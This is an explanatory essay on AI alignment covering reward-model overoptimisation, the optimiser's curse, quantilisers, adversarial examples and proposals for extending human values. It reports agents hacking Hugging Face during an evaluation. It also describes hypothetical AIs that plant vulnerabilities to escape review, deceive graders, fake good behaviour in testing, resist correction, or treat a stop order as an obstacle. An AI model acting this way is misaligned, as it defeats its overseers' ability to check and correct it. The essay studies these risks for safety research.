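Agents can also find ways to cheat that go well beyond the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an option the evaluation's designers had not foreseen.

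A system can cheat even if it has learned what people want. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says she once worried that a robot asked to tidy a room would destroy a house of cards because it had not learned that anyone cared about it. Language models have now learned this sort of thing. She now worries that developers train a model to get high scores from a reward model, and have no dependable way to make its knowledge of human wishes the target instead. In her example, a coding model earns rewards when people accept its changes to a company's software. Later, when it has more freedom and people check its work less, its best strategy is to plant a vulnerability that lets it add changes without review.

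Developers could ask the model directly whether people would approve of a plan. Dragan considers this promising, but the answers are unstable. In one of her examples, a model that had to explain its answer refused to make people merely think they were happy, but it agreed when it only had to say yes or no. A search over plans could exploit this by finding a plan description that gets a yes.

### Scale under moderate and strong pressure

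Larger reward models help under moderate optimization pressure, such as choosing the best of a few hundred answers. The evidence is fairly consistent across models from 3 million to 72 billion parameters, at least where the judges agree on what makes an answer good. Larger models also help under stronger pressure of the same kind, because answer quality peaks later and at a higher level. But quality can still peak when the reward model is fixed, and the extra data needed to raise that peak grows very quickly.

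In these studies, larger models were not reliably more robust against a guided search. The evidence here is much more limited, since it comes mostly from three reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. It agrees with the experiments on language models without adversarial training, in which size helped on some tasks but not on others.

These experiments mostly vary the evaluator and keep the search the same, but a more capable AI would probably search harder too. For best-of-n selection, a fairly small improvement in the evaluator could be enough to match a much larger search. In the earlier illustration, a thousand times as many answers would raise $d$ from 2.5 to 3.6, and lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.14 would move the peak to match. Reinforcement learning would require a larger improvement. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training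 steps, so doubling the training about doubles $d$.

Fresh judgements can make up some of the difference. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide a training run into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons at each stage, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\ln k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, which the researchers did not test. The benefit has the same source as KataGo's improvement through self-play, but it depends on judges who can still tell good options from bad ones at every stage.

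Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The models they studied were far too weak to do this, but the agents of 2026 already look for ways to deceive their graders.

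## Whether a superintelligence's options resemble natural or worst-case inputs

The reward models in those experiments mostly scored short answers to ordinary questions, whereas a superintelligence would score plans it had thought up itself. Some alignment researchers expect its highest-scoring plans to resemble adversarial examples, even if nobody attacks it. Others think these researchers are wrongly imagining an AI that searches every conceivable plan for the highest score.

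### How a search could produce its own worst case

The worst-case argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluator that has learned from human judgements will misjudge some options.
2. A search for high scores favours the options that the evaluator overrates.
3. The evaluator is least reliable on options unlike any that people have judged, and many of a superintelligence's options will be like that.
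4. The option that a superintelligence picks is therefore likely to be one that its evaluator badly overrates, with no outside attacker involved.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, because researchers found errors in nearly every classifier, Go program and reward model they attacked. Premise 3 is more speculative. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, quotes a defence of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but that a superintelligence would meet them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection gave people desires that usually led to children, but people then invented contraception, which let them satisfy those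 desires without having children.

New ideas are also hard to evaluate because an evaluator has to judge them by their familiar parts. Suppose it has learned that people approve of ending loneliness, of attentive friends and of free services. It might give a very high score to a plan that replaces everyone's friends with free, attentive machines. Each part resembles something people liked, but the evaluator has never learned what people think of the combination. Having new ideas is a large part of what intelligence is for, so developers can't avoid the problem by limiting the AI to familiar ones.

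Novelty alone would only raise the evaluator's average error, as unfamiliar picture styles did for CLIP. The evaluator would face worst-case inputs only if the AI's search tended to select options that the evaluator misjudges, which is why premise 2 is so important.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company is choosing among ten projects that would all earn the same amount. Its estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about $1.5 million too high on average. The average overestimate rises to about $2.5 million with a hundred projects and about $4.9 million with a million projects. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimiser's curse.

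The curse doesn't depend on the projects being equally good. Let $V_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $U_i$ its score, and let $i^*$ be the option with the highest score. If the errors average zero for every option, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{i^*}]\ \ge\ \max_i V_i\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, and that score is right on average. The second holds because the chosen option can't be better than the truly best one. So the chosen option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

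If errors are equally large for every project, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the company merely earns less than it expected. The curse does more damage when the evaluator is much less accurate on some options than on others, as premise 3 implies.

For example, suppose the true quality of both familiar and novel plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar plans and 3 on novel ones. An AI scores 1,000 familiar plans and 10 novel ones, then picks the plan with the highest score. On average, the top-scoring familiar plan scores about 3.6 and has a true quality of 2.9, while the top-scoring novel plan scores about 4.9 and has a true quality of 0.5. The AI will pick a novel plan about three times in four, although only 1% of the plans are novel and the top-scoring familiar plan is usually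 much better.

The AI could correct for this by discounting scores it has less reason to trust. Using the earlier formula for expected quality, it would multiply a familiar plan's score by 0.8 and a novel plan's score by 0.1. The top familiar plan would then count for 2.9 and the top novel plan for 0.5, so the AI would usually choose the familiar one. But a novel plan that really is excellent, with a score of 4, would count for only 0.4, so an AI that applied the discount strictly would seldom do anything new.

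The correction also requires the AI to know how large its errors are. If it believes its errors on some novel plans have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true figure is 3, it will hardly discount those plans. A wide search will then tend to choose them for the same reason it chose overrated plans before. A cautious AI could assume the worst about its accuracy wherever it is unsure, but it would still have to recognise where it is unsure.

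Carlsmith describes a more extreme possibility, which alignment researchers call extremal Goodhart. Slightly wrong values may agree closely with the right ones across a limited set of options, but the agreement may disappear across a vastly larger set. A very high score under the wrong values would then be no evidence that an option is good. The best guess would be that the top-scoring option is no better than a random arrangement of matter, which would be worth nothing to people.

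Carlsmith has not yet seen a rigorous version of this argument. It also seems to imply that two people with slightly different values would each find the other's ideal world worthless, and perhaps that the same would be true of one person at two different ages. AIs differ from people more than people differ from one another, so the argument could still be right about AIs. But if it implies that any small difference in values leads to disaster, it also implies that we should be just as worried about giving a person a superintelligence's power.

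### Generating faces and maximising a score

An older worry about AI was that programmers would leave something out of its values. For example, an AI that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of the best one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for weaknesses in the wider argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* credits Grace with the hopeful comparison of an AI learning human values to image generators, which learn faces in full detail.

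The comparison weakens the older worry, but drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the picture that scores highest as a face. A generator learns the range of real photographs and produces new pictures within it. Nothing in its basic training favours a picture that is more face-like than a real face. Some generators turn a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting every number to its central value gives an ordinary face. If a program instead adjusts the pixels to raise an image classifier's score for "face", the result can be a bizarre pattern unlike any real photograph.

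Whether natural or worst-case inputs are the right comparison for an AI's values depends on what the AI does with those values. Carlsmith notes that people who ask current models for the most cat-like picture possible get sensible pictures of cats. He leans towards a different test, which is to search for the picture that a classifier scores highest, because a system may not know what its own evaluator would score highest, just as people may not know which food would taste best to them. He also considers the question conceptually unclear, and notes that nobody knows what such a search would find in a human brain.

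A generator could propose plans in the same way, by producing the kind of plan that sensible people make. We would usually want plans that are better than typical ones, however, so developers would have to add an evaluator. The system might draw plans $x$ from the generator's distribution $\gamma$ and keep only those whose score $s(x)$ is at least $c$:

$$\gamma(x\mid s(x)\ge c)$$

With a low cutoff $c$, almost every plan passes and the system behaves like the generator. As $c$ rises, fewer plans pass, until the system accepts only the highest-scoring plan the generator could produce. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about systems that stay close to the generator, but much less so about systems with a very high cutoff.

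The generator's training data also has to cover the right material. A generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would probably struggle to draw a good face, however strongly a classifier pushed it toward one. Similarly, if the best plans are quite unlike anything people have done, a generator trained on human plans may rarely produce them.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser is designed to select only mildly. It ranks the generator's options by score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 1%, it draws from the plans that score in the top 1%, each weighted by how often the generator would produce it. It doesn't favour the highest-scoring plan, whose score is likely to be an overestimate because of the optimiser's curse.

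This rule limits the harm that errors in the evaluator can do. An option in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the generator, and every other option becomes impossible. For any measure of harm $c(x)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(x)]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(x)]$$

If one in a million of the generator's plans would be catastrophic, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% picks a catastrophic plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, even if the evaluator gives every such plan a perfect score. Choosing the best of $n$ independent options has a similar guarantee, because it makes no option more than $n$ times as likely. Best-of-100 selection can therefore make a plan at most 100 times as likely, which is the same limit as the quantiliser's.

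This protects better than a penalty on KL divergence, which limits only an average and lets a few options become enormously more likely. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a divergence of only 0.0003 nats allowed one group of errors to become ten trillion times as likely. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1% could make those errors at most a hundred times as likely.

The limit is useful only if the generator is safe. A generator that picked uniformly from all possible sequences of actions would rarely produce anything sensible, and its top 1% might be full of dangerous plans. An imperfect model of human behaviour might produce a catastrophic plan once in a thousand decisions when people would do so once in a billion, and the guarantee would then be calculated from the model's higher rate.

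Risks also add up over repeated decisions, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach about 63%, compared with about 1% for the unselected generator. And if only one in a trillion of the generator's plans is as good as the plan we want, the system needs a $q$ near one in a trillion to find it reliably, which makes the limit on harm too loose to offer practical protection. Mild selection works best for finding plans that a capable person might have thought of on a good day.

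### An agent with no wish to fool itself

People choose from the few plans they think of, not from every possible plan. Someone deciding how to spend a Saturday with a brother picks the idea that sounds most fun, and doesn't search for a strange sentence that would make any plan sound irresistible. Some alignment researchers conclude that the worst-case argument applies to an AI that wants high scores, but not to one that wants the things the scores are supposed to measure.

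The difference is like that between a student who wants high marks from a particular teacher and one who wants to understand physics. At first they behave alike, because studying serves both aims. As the first student gets cleverer, flattery and tricks become better ways to get marks, but they don't help the second student understand physics. The second student's idea of understanding doesn't have to be perfect, because a student with a slightly different idea would also learn a lot of physics.

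An agent that cares about something can also protect its judgement. A person might decline to spend an evening with a skilled cult recruiter because they expect to be persuaded for bad reasons. An AI that wanted to cure patients could avoid lines of thought likely to confuse it, because a confused AI would cure fewer people. On this view, the AI's values direct its search, so the AI has no reason to search for errors in them.

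The distinction is real, but choosing the top-rated option can pick out errors even when nobody intends it to. The optimiser's curse applied to a company that honestly wanted the best project. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n selection picked answers that the reward model overrated, although the model writing the answers wasn't trying to exploit it. Similarly, an AI that sincerely wanted to cure patients could draft a thousand treatments and carry out the one whose benefits it had most overestimated.

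Such an AI could consider fewer drafts or distrust surprisingly high scores. Being able to tell when its judgement was failing would help most, but sometimes it can't. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring, so it couldn't have used that estimate to tell when to be careful.

Training may also turn an AI that cares about patients into one that cares about scores. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a hypothetical future AI that learns from rewards somewhat as a brain does. Its learning process keeps adjusting its motivations to predict reward more accurately. The essay argues that this adjustment tends to go too far, so that the motivations fit the errors in the reward as well as its intended content. If human approval were part of the reward, the AI might force people to approve. Developers could avoid this by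 stopping the adjustment early, but the AI's motivations would then match their intentions less closely.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI's values can be mistaken even if it applies them accurately. Suppose an AI learned that a cured patient is one who reports no symptoms. If it protects its judgement, it will keep accurately estimating which treatments lead to that result, but it has no reason to bring its idea of a cure closer to what people mean by one. It might then favour heavy sedation. Its developers would see an error in its evaluator, while the AI would regard sedation as an unusually effective treatment. It might even resist correction, since an AI with a different idea of a cure would achieve less of what it currently values.

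This reply therefore weakens premise 2 more than premise 1. An AI that cares about outcomes has less reason to seek out flaws in its own judgement, but its idea of a good outcome still has to be close enough to ours.

### Correcting the evaluator during the search

Another reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current language model is likely to give. Developers can keep it right by training it on new human judgements at each stage, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation. If the language model starts to exploit an error, its strange answers appear in the next batch and people mark them down.

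On this view, poor worst-case robustness mainly means that people have to judge more answers during training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each adversarial example, so a larger reward model might need fewer corrections.

How well this works depends on how far each correction generalises. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 weaknesses. Developers need 1,000 rounds of feedback if each round fixes one weakness, but only about ten if each round fixes half of those that remain. The Go experiments fell between these cases, and their results were not very encouraging. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but after nine rounds a new adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.

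Even an unsophisticated optimisation process can exploit an evaluator, because it can quickly test far more answers than people can judge. The human judgements may also be wrong. In one well-known case, people approved of a simulated robot hand that had learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* worries that asking people to rate arbitrary situations would be slow, and could be dangerous if human values have adversarial examples of their own.

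A correction may also come too late to undo what the model has already learned. Suppose people notice that the language model has been earning rewards by misleading the reward model. Further training might remove the habit, or it might teach the model to mislead people in ways they don't notice. To avoid this, developers could retrain from a copy saved before the misleading began, using the corrected reward model. They could repeat this until people approve of the result. The final model would then never have been rewarded for any exploit that people had found. This would take more computation and more human judgements than ordinary training.

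Those who favour regular feedback can answer that a fooled reward model usually does little harm, because it produces a worse chatbot, customers complain, and the company has a strong incentive to fix it. That seems right for products whose faults show up quickly. The argument is much less reassuring for a plan to reorganise an economy, since people would have to judge the plan before anyone carried it out, and might have only the AI's own description and forecasts to judge it by.

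### Following instructions instead of maximising values

Carlsmith accepts much of the worst-case argument. He grants that an AI optimising extremely hard for even slightly wrong long-term goals would create a world with almost no value to people. His main reply is that nobody needs to build that AI. He thinks developers should aim for one that follows instructions safely and refuses certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

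He expects this to tolerate more error, because refusing an action is closer to classification than to maximisation. An image classifier that has learned an odd representation of cats can still recognise most new photographs of cats, even if the picture it scores highest looks nothing like one. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

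Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in unusual cases. Such an AI might still refuse every lie that mattered in practice. People's ideas of honesty differ too, and we can often trust two people in the same situation even though they would disagree about a far-fetched example.

Where schmonesty differs from honesty, the most schmonest action available might be strange, but it probably wouldn't involve a catastrophe like taking over the world. A slightly wrong idea of honesty doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to seek power, whereas a slightly wrong long-term goal does, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

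#### When a search pushes against the rules

People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making a company profitable over ten years. The AI would then combine a search with its rules:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in A,\ F(x)=1} U(x)$$

Suppose an AI chooses whichever plan best achieves its assigned result, among the plans its rules permit. If the assigned result is to make money, and 10,000 of the plans it considers would do so by breaking the law, rules that correctly reject 99.9% of those plans still permit ten. If even one of the ten would make more money than every legal plan, the AI chooses an illegal plan. The rules are a classifier, as Carlsmith says, but the AI's search concentrates on the cases they get wrong.

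Carlsmith discusses this problem, usually called the "nearest unblocked neighbour", in which developers block one harmful method and the AI finds a similar one they didn't block. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. He considers this one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach, along with deciding how much weight the AI should give the rules. An AI that gives them too little weight will break them when the stakes are high enough, while one that treats them as absolute may become obsessed with the tiniest chance of breaking one. Carlsmith currently guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea.

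In his approach, developers can supplement the rules by limiting what the AI can do. If it had only 50 illegal ways to make money instead of 10,000, a 99.9% reliable rule would let through 0.05 of them on average. Such limits are most realistic for AIs of intermediate ability. A superintelligence might have so many ways to gain power that even very reliable rules would miss some.

Carlsmith also questions premise 3. He thinks the move from safe testing to real responsibility might not have to take an AI far outside its training. Developers could increase its abilities only while it had no dangerous opportunities, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on real tasks by checking a random sample. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks people would check, the unchecked ones would be the same kind of tasks it was trained on. This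 sampling would work only if people, perhaps with help from other AIs, could judge the sampled work correctly.

Carlsmith also worries that an AI might behave well during testing to win trust, and that tolerance of small errors does not protect against deliberate deception. He adds that AIs that could destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than image classifiers. A commenter on his essay doubts that current training methods would instill such rules deeply. The commenter thinks the AI would plan to finish its task and would therefore treat an order to stop as an obstacle. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives. He hopes that safer, less capable AIs will help researchers find a better method first.

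Carlsmith's approach mostly postpones the problem of extrapolating values. An AI that follows instructions can leave people to decide what is good, so it doesn't need a complete account of human values. But if people ask it for the best new form of government, its rules will only exclude some candidates. Something still has to rank the rest, and the worst-case argument applies just as much to that ranking.

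### Four questions about a design

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of machine in mind. The table compares five designs by where their options come from, whether the evaluator's score selects among them, how strong that selection is, and whether anyone corrects the evaluator on the options the search reaches. It starts with the designs whose options are most like natural inputs.

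| Design | Source of options | Does the score select? | Strength of selection | Correction of the evaluator | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A model of what people would do | No | None | Not needed | Larger models do better under natural shift, but CLIP did much worse on styles absent from its training |
| Quantiliser, or best of a few | A model of what people would do | Yes | Limited to a fixed multiple of each option's original probability | Usually none | Moderate best-of-n selection improved true scores, and more so with larger reward models |
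| Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward model | The AI, as training changes it | Yes | Grows with training | None | True scores rose and then fell, with a later peak for larger reward models |
| Reinforcement learning with new outside judgements | The AI, as training changes it | Yes | Grows with training | Repeated | Game results corrected many of KataGo's errors in self-play, but new adversaries still beat it |
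| Unbounded maximisation | Everything the AI can describe | Yes | As strong as possible | None | No direct test; a guided search fooled a 3-billion-parameter reward model in 99.3% of cases |

The encouraging evidence about average-case robustness is relevant to a system that imitates people. But an imitator's plans are roughly as good as those of the people it learned from. A superintelligence would presumably have to make better plans than that, through selection, further training or both.

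For the middle rows, neither average accuracy nor resistance to the worst attack predicts the outcome very well. Overoptimisation experiments are more informative because they measure what happens at a given strength of selection. They suggest that a better evaluator allows a stronger search, so scale helps here. For unbounded maximisation, the worst-case evidence is the most relevant. A guided search for a high score is a fairly close small-scale version of it, although editing a short text for 512 steps is far more limited than searching over everything.

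A single AI can belong in several rows. Developers typically train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning, and may finally choose the best of several answers. The effects of these stages multiply. If reinforcement learning makes a certain plan 1,000 times as likely as under imitation, choosing the best of 100 plans could make it up to 100,000 times as likely, but someone who examined only the last stage would see at most a 100-fold increase.

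Mild selection can also lead to strong optimisation if one of the permitted plans is to start a powerful search. For example, a quantiliser that imitates a company's managers might tell another AI to maximise profit. Its guarantee still holds, so it is at most $1/q$ times as likely to do this as the managers are. But the guarantee is only useful if managers rarely make such decisions, and these decisions become more common as managers hand more of their work to AI.

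## Novel options with no agreed right answer

Calling a judgement wrong requires some idea of the right one. Studies of natural shift and studies of attacks both take the right answer as known, so researchers could always fill in $y$, the correct answer, in the error formulas. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it comes from a new website, and a harmful request is still harmful when disguised as a role-play.

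Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state this assumption openly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They count an altered picture as misclassified if the answer differs from the label people gave the original. Whether a number is prime has a correct answer whatever people think, but the researchers find it much harder to say what an altered picture really shows, since it is no longer a photograph of a real scene.

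For some of the options a superintelligence might devise, nobody could fill in $y$ at all. The evaluator would return a score anyway.

### An example: which minds to create

Suppose an AI is choosing between two plans for settling another planet. The first creates 10 billion people much like us, each with a wellbeing of 80 on some scale. The second creates a trillion digital minds, each mildly content, with a wellbeing of 1. The second plan produces more total wellbeing (1 trillion versus 800 billion), but the first produces a higher average (80 versus 1). If computer programs can't feel anything, the second plan is worth nothing by either measure. Someone who cares about total wellbeing should therefore prefer the second plan only if they think the probability that the digital minds have feelings is above 0.8.

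Whether the evaluator is wrong to rank the digital minds first depends on how to add up wellbeing and on whether a program can feel, and people agree on neither. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites a survey by Ladak and Caviola on whether AI systems could ever have real feelings. About 25% of the public thought it possible, 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure, so an AI that gave any one of these answers would agree with at most 44% of people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), however, reports a survey in which both 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults thought it more likely than not that AI systems would have subjective experience by the end of the century, though each group was divided on many of the moral and policy questions. The public's answers may depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

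Accuracy and attack success rate have no meaning here until someone chooses whose answer counts. Researchers could still test for consistency, as they do with reworded benchmark questions, because a ranking that changes with the wording is faulty whatever the right answer is. But an evaluator could pass this test and still have a preference that most people would find appalling.

### Whether people would come to agree

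Sometimes people have no view of an option only because they don't understand it. Hardly anyone can judge a new drug from its chemical formula, but nearly everyone would reject it if they learned that it caused blindness. In these cases the right answer exists before anyone gives it, so average-case and worst-case error mean what they usually do. Developers could explain a sample of options to people and compare their informed judgements with the evaluator's earlier scores, though explaining each option might take a lot of work.

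People can agree about very strange inputs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, adjusting each one to make two adversarially trained classifiers disagree strongly about it. Sixty people then chose between the classifiers' two answers. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

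That second result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because on every picture one of the pair had to match the person's choice and the other had to miss it, so their average agreement had to be about 50%. In a fairer comparison, 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had evidently not taught these models to classify unusual pictures as people do, which is a reason not to treat resistance to attacks as a sign of human-like judgement.

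For other options, people might agree only after long reflection, and the outcome might depend on how the reflection went. Two groups with the same values could hear the same arguments about digital minds in a different order and settle on different answers. Suppose one course of reflection would lead people to value a plan at $y_1$ and another would lead them to value it at $y_2$. Then for any score $h$,

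$$\max\big(|h-y_1|,\ |h-y_2|\big)\ \ge\ \frac{|y_1-y_2|}{2}$$

If the two values are 0.2 and 0.8, any score is at least 0.3 away from one of them, regardless of scale or adversarial training. Experiments could measure how far apart different courses of reflection end up and test whether an AI predicts where each one leads, but they could not establish which course people ought to take.

Some disagreements would survive any amount of reflection. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them even in simple perception. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they generated pictures of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to neural networks, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. Nobody had written these digits, so there was no intended answer. In 116,715 judgements by 246 people, answers varied substantially for more than half of the pictures.

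Wei and colleagues then trained networks to predict the answers. Training on the whole group's judgements raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and further training on one person's judgements added about 5 points for that person. The personal version did better for 241 of the 246 people. Researchers could test an AI's predictions of each person's moral judgements in the same way, and could also attack those predictions, but someone would still have to decide whose view the AI should act on.

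### Whether human values fail on unusual inputs

Even where people agree, their agreement may be unreliable. The alignment researcher Wei Dai argues that human values probably have the same weaknesses as machine-learning systems. Those values formed in familiar situations, and they may lead to sensible judgments in only a small fraction of possible situations and nearly random ones in the rest.

On this argument, an AI that sincerely wanted to help could do great damage. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas couldn't keep up, or offer them entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. By trying to learn what people most want, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It might also come up with moral arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

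Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation, and thinks attackers have the advantage. An AI trying to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but one trying to protect them has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference.

One objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken, because there is no standard by which to judge them wrong. Dai replies that some values already seem more arbitrary than others. A value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain would seem less worth following than one with deep philosophical reasons behind it, and a random verdict on an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Dai is appealing to intuition here and admits to having no formal account. Another critic suggests that people would be indifferent between two situations they could not comprehend.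 That seems right for situations too strange to picture, but people may also misjudge situations they wrongly think they understand.

#### Pictures altered to mislead people

Some experimental evidence suggests that adversarial examples work on people, though all the evidence cited here concerns perception. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten neural networks at once, changing each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. They showed 38 people the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. As a control, the researchers also added the pattern of changes upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the pattern the right way up than with it flipped. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial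 Perturbations* (2023) puts the fall in accuracy at about 10%.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team with many of the same members, report that brief viewing raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. This may not be an independent confirmation, because the group sizes are the same as in the earlier study.

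The other experiments had no time limit and used smaller changes. People saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With changes of at most 2 out of 255, they picked the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the pictures picked that copy 85.3% of the time. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16, the human bias in this experiment was about 5 to 7 percentage points. When asked directly what the pictures showed, participants were rarely wrong, so these small changes shifted a weak preference and did not cause gross errors.

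The effect is far larger when the changes are larger and come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), described earlier, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. But Gaziv and colleagues measure error against the original label, and if most people say that an altered picture of a dog shows a bird, "bird" may now be the right answer.

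Other results give less support to the idea that people and networks share weaknesses. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier kinds of adversarial image and found that people's agreement with networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that a search can find weaknesses in human judgement. They are weak evidence about values, because no participant made a moral judgement. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether similar changes could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy.

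#### The reply from explicit reasoning

People can also stop and think, and Elsayed and colleagues report that their altered pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Some alignment researchers therefore doubt Dai's analogy. They accept that quick, intuitive value judgements may go badly wrong in new environments, but point out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. An image classifier, by contrast, can fail on a picture almost identical to one it classifies correctly.

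Dai replies that reasoning and intuition do check each other, but can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories show that other humans can exploit this, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. Careful discussion might eventually correct such mistakes, though perhaps only for the few people who are good at such discussion.

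The record of human reasoning is also strongest on questions where real-world results expose mistakes, as when a badly designed bridge falls down, but ethical questions have no such test.

### Two proposals for extending human concepts

If people can't judge every new option, an AI might have to extend their concepts for them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that much of philosophy consists of extending concepts. Philosophers propose a general principle, test it on unusual cases, and revise either the principle or their intuitions until the two agree. Carlsmith wants AIs to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because ethics may have no objectively correct method, and people may still care whether an AI uses their own.

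Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of such philosophy by default. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives some reasons to agree, including that philosophy needs no physical experiments and that AIs could plausibly copy whatever allows people to do it. Carlsmith thinks it is harder to make an AI reason this way when it could reason in some other way.

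Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A superintelligence might foresee that people would approve of a plan if it were explained one way and reject it if it were explained another way. The AI couldn't settle the matter by asking them, because the way it asked would determine the answer. It would need its own concept of manipulation, which would have to be close to ours. Carlsmith generally thinks that AIs can be safe with somewhat alien concepts, but he makes an exception for cases like this one, where mistakes are subtle and could be catastrophic.

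The main objection is that people do philosophy differently, so someone has to choose whose version the AI should follow. Carlsmith raises this himself and compares it to the question of whom an AI should be aligned with, but does not try to answer it. His proposal therefore helps most where careful people would reach similar conclusions. He reports no experiments in the essay but suggests several, including training AIs on good examples of people extending a concept to a real case, and letting AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting to see what they conclude.

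Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, wants to give AI a built-in ability to extend human values to new situations. He describes roughly three steps: notice that a situation is unfamiliar, find the features that matter, and weigh the relevant concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts but poor at noticing when a description omits something important. An explicit mechanism for all three steps could shape the AI's goals from the start, whereas an AI that only became more intelligent might work out what people would want without making that its goal.

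According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong informally tested Claude Fable 5 by describing a similar scene, but he called the chicken a small, pale and slightly stupid "fellow". The model identified the allusion to Plato but still classified the fellow as human. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, and a single prompt is weak evidence. The example illustrates the weakness he wants to fix, but it doesn't test his remedy, whose details he has not published.

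The main difficulty with this proposal is checking the result. Armstrong hopes to test, and partly prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any person would. But that requires a standard for extending values well, and he accepts that physical evidence can't correct a theory of values as it can a factual theory. He also concedes that the research would probably make AIs generally more capable, which could make a failure more dangerous.

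A study like that of Reznik and colleagues, with unfamiliar policies in place of pictures, could test part of both proposals. An AI would first predict people's verdicts on the policies, and people would then judge them after someone other than the AI had explained them thoroughly. If people largely agreed, the researchers could measure how often the AI had extended their concepts the way they did. If they did not, those policies would have no single verdict to predict.
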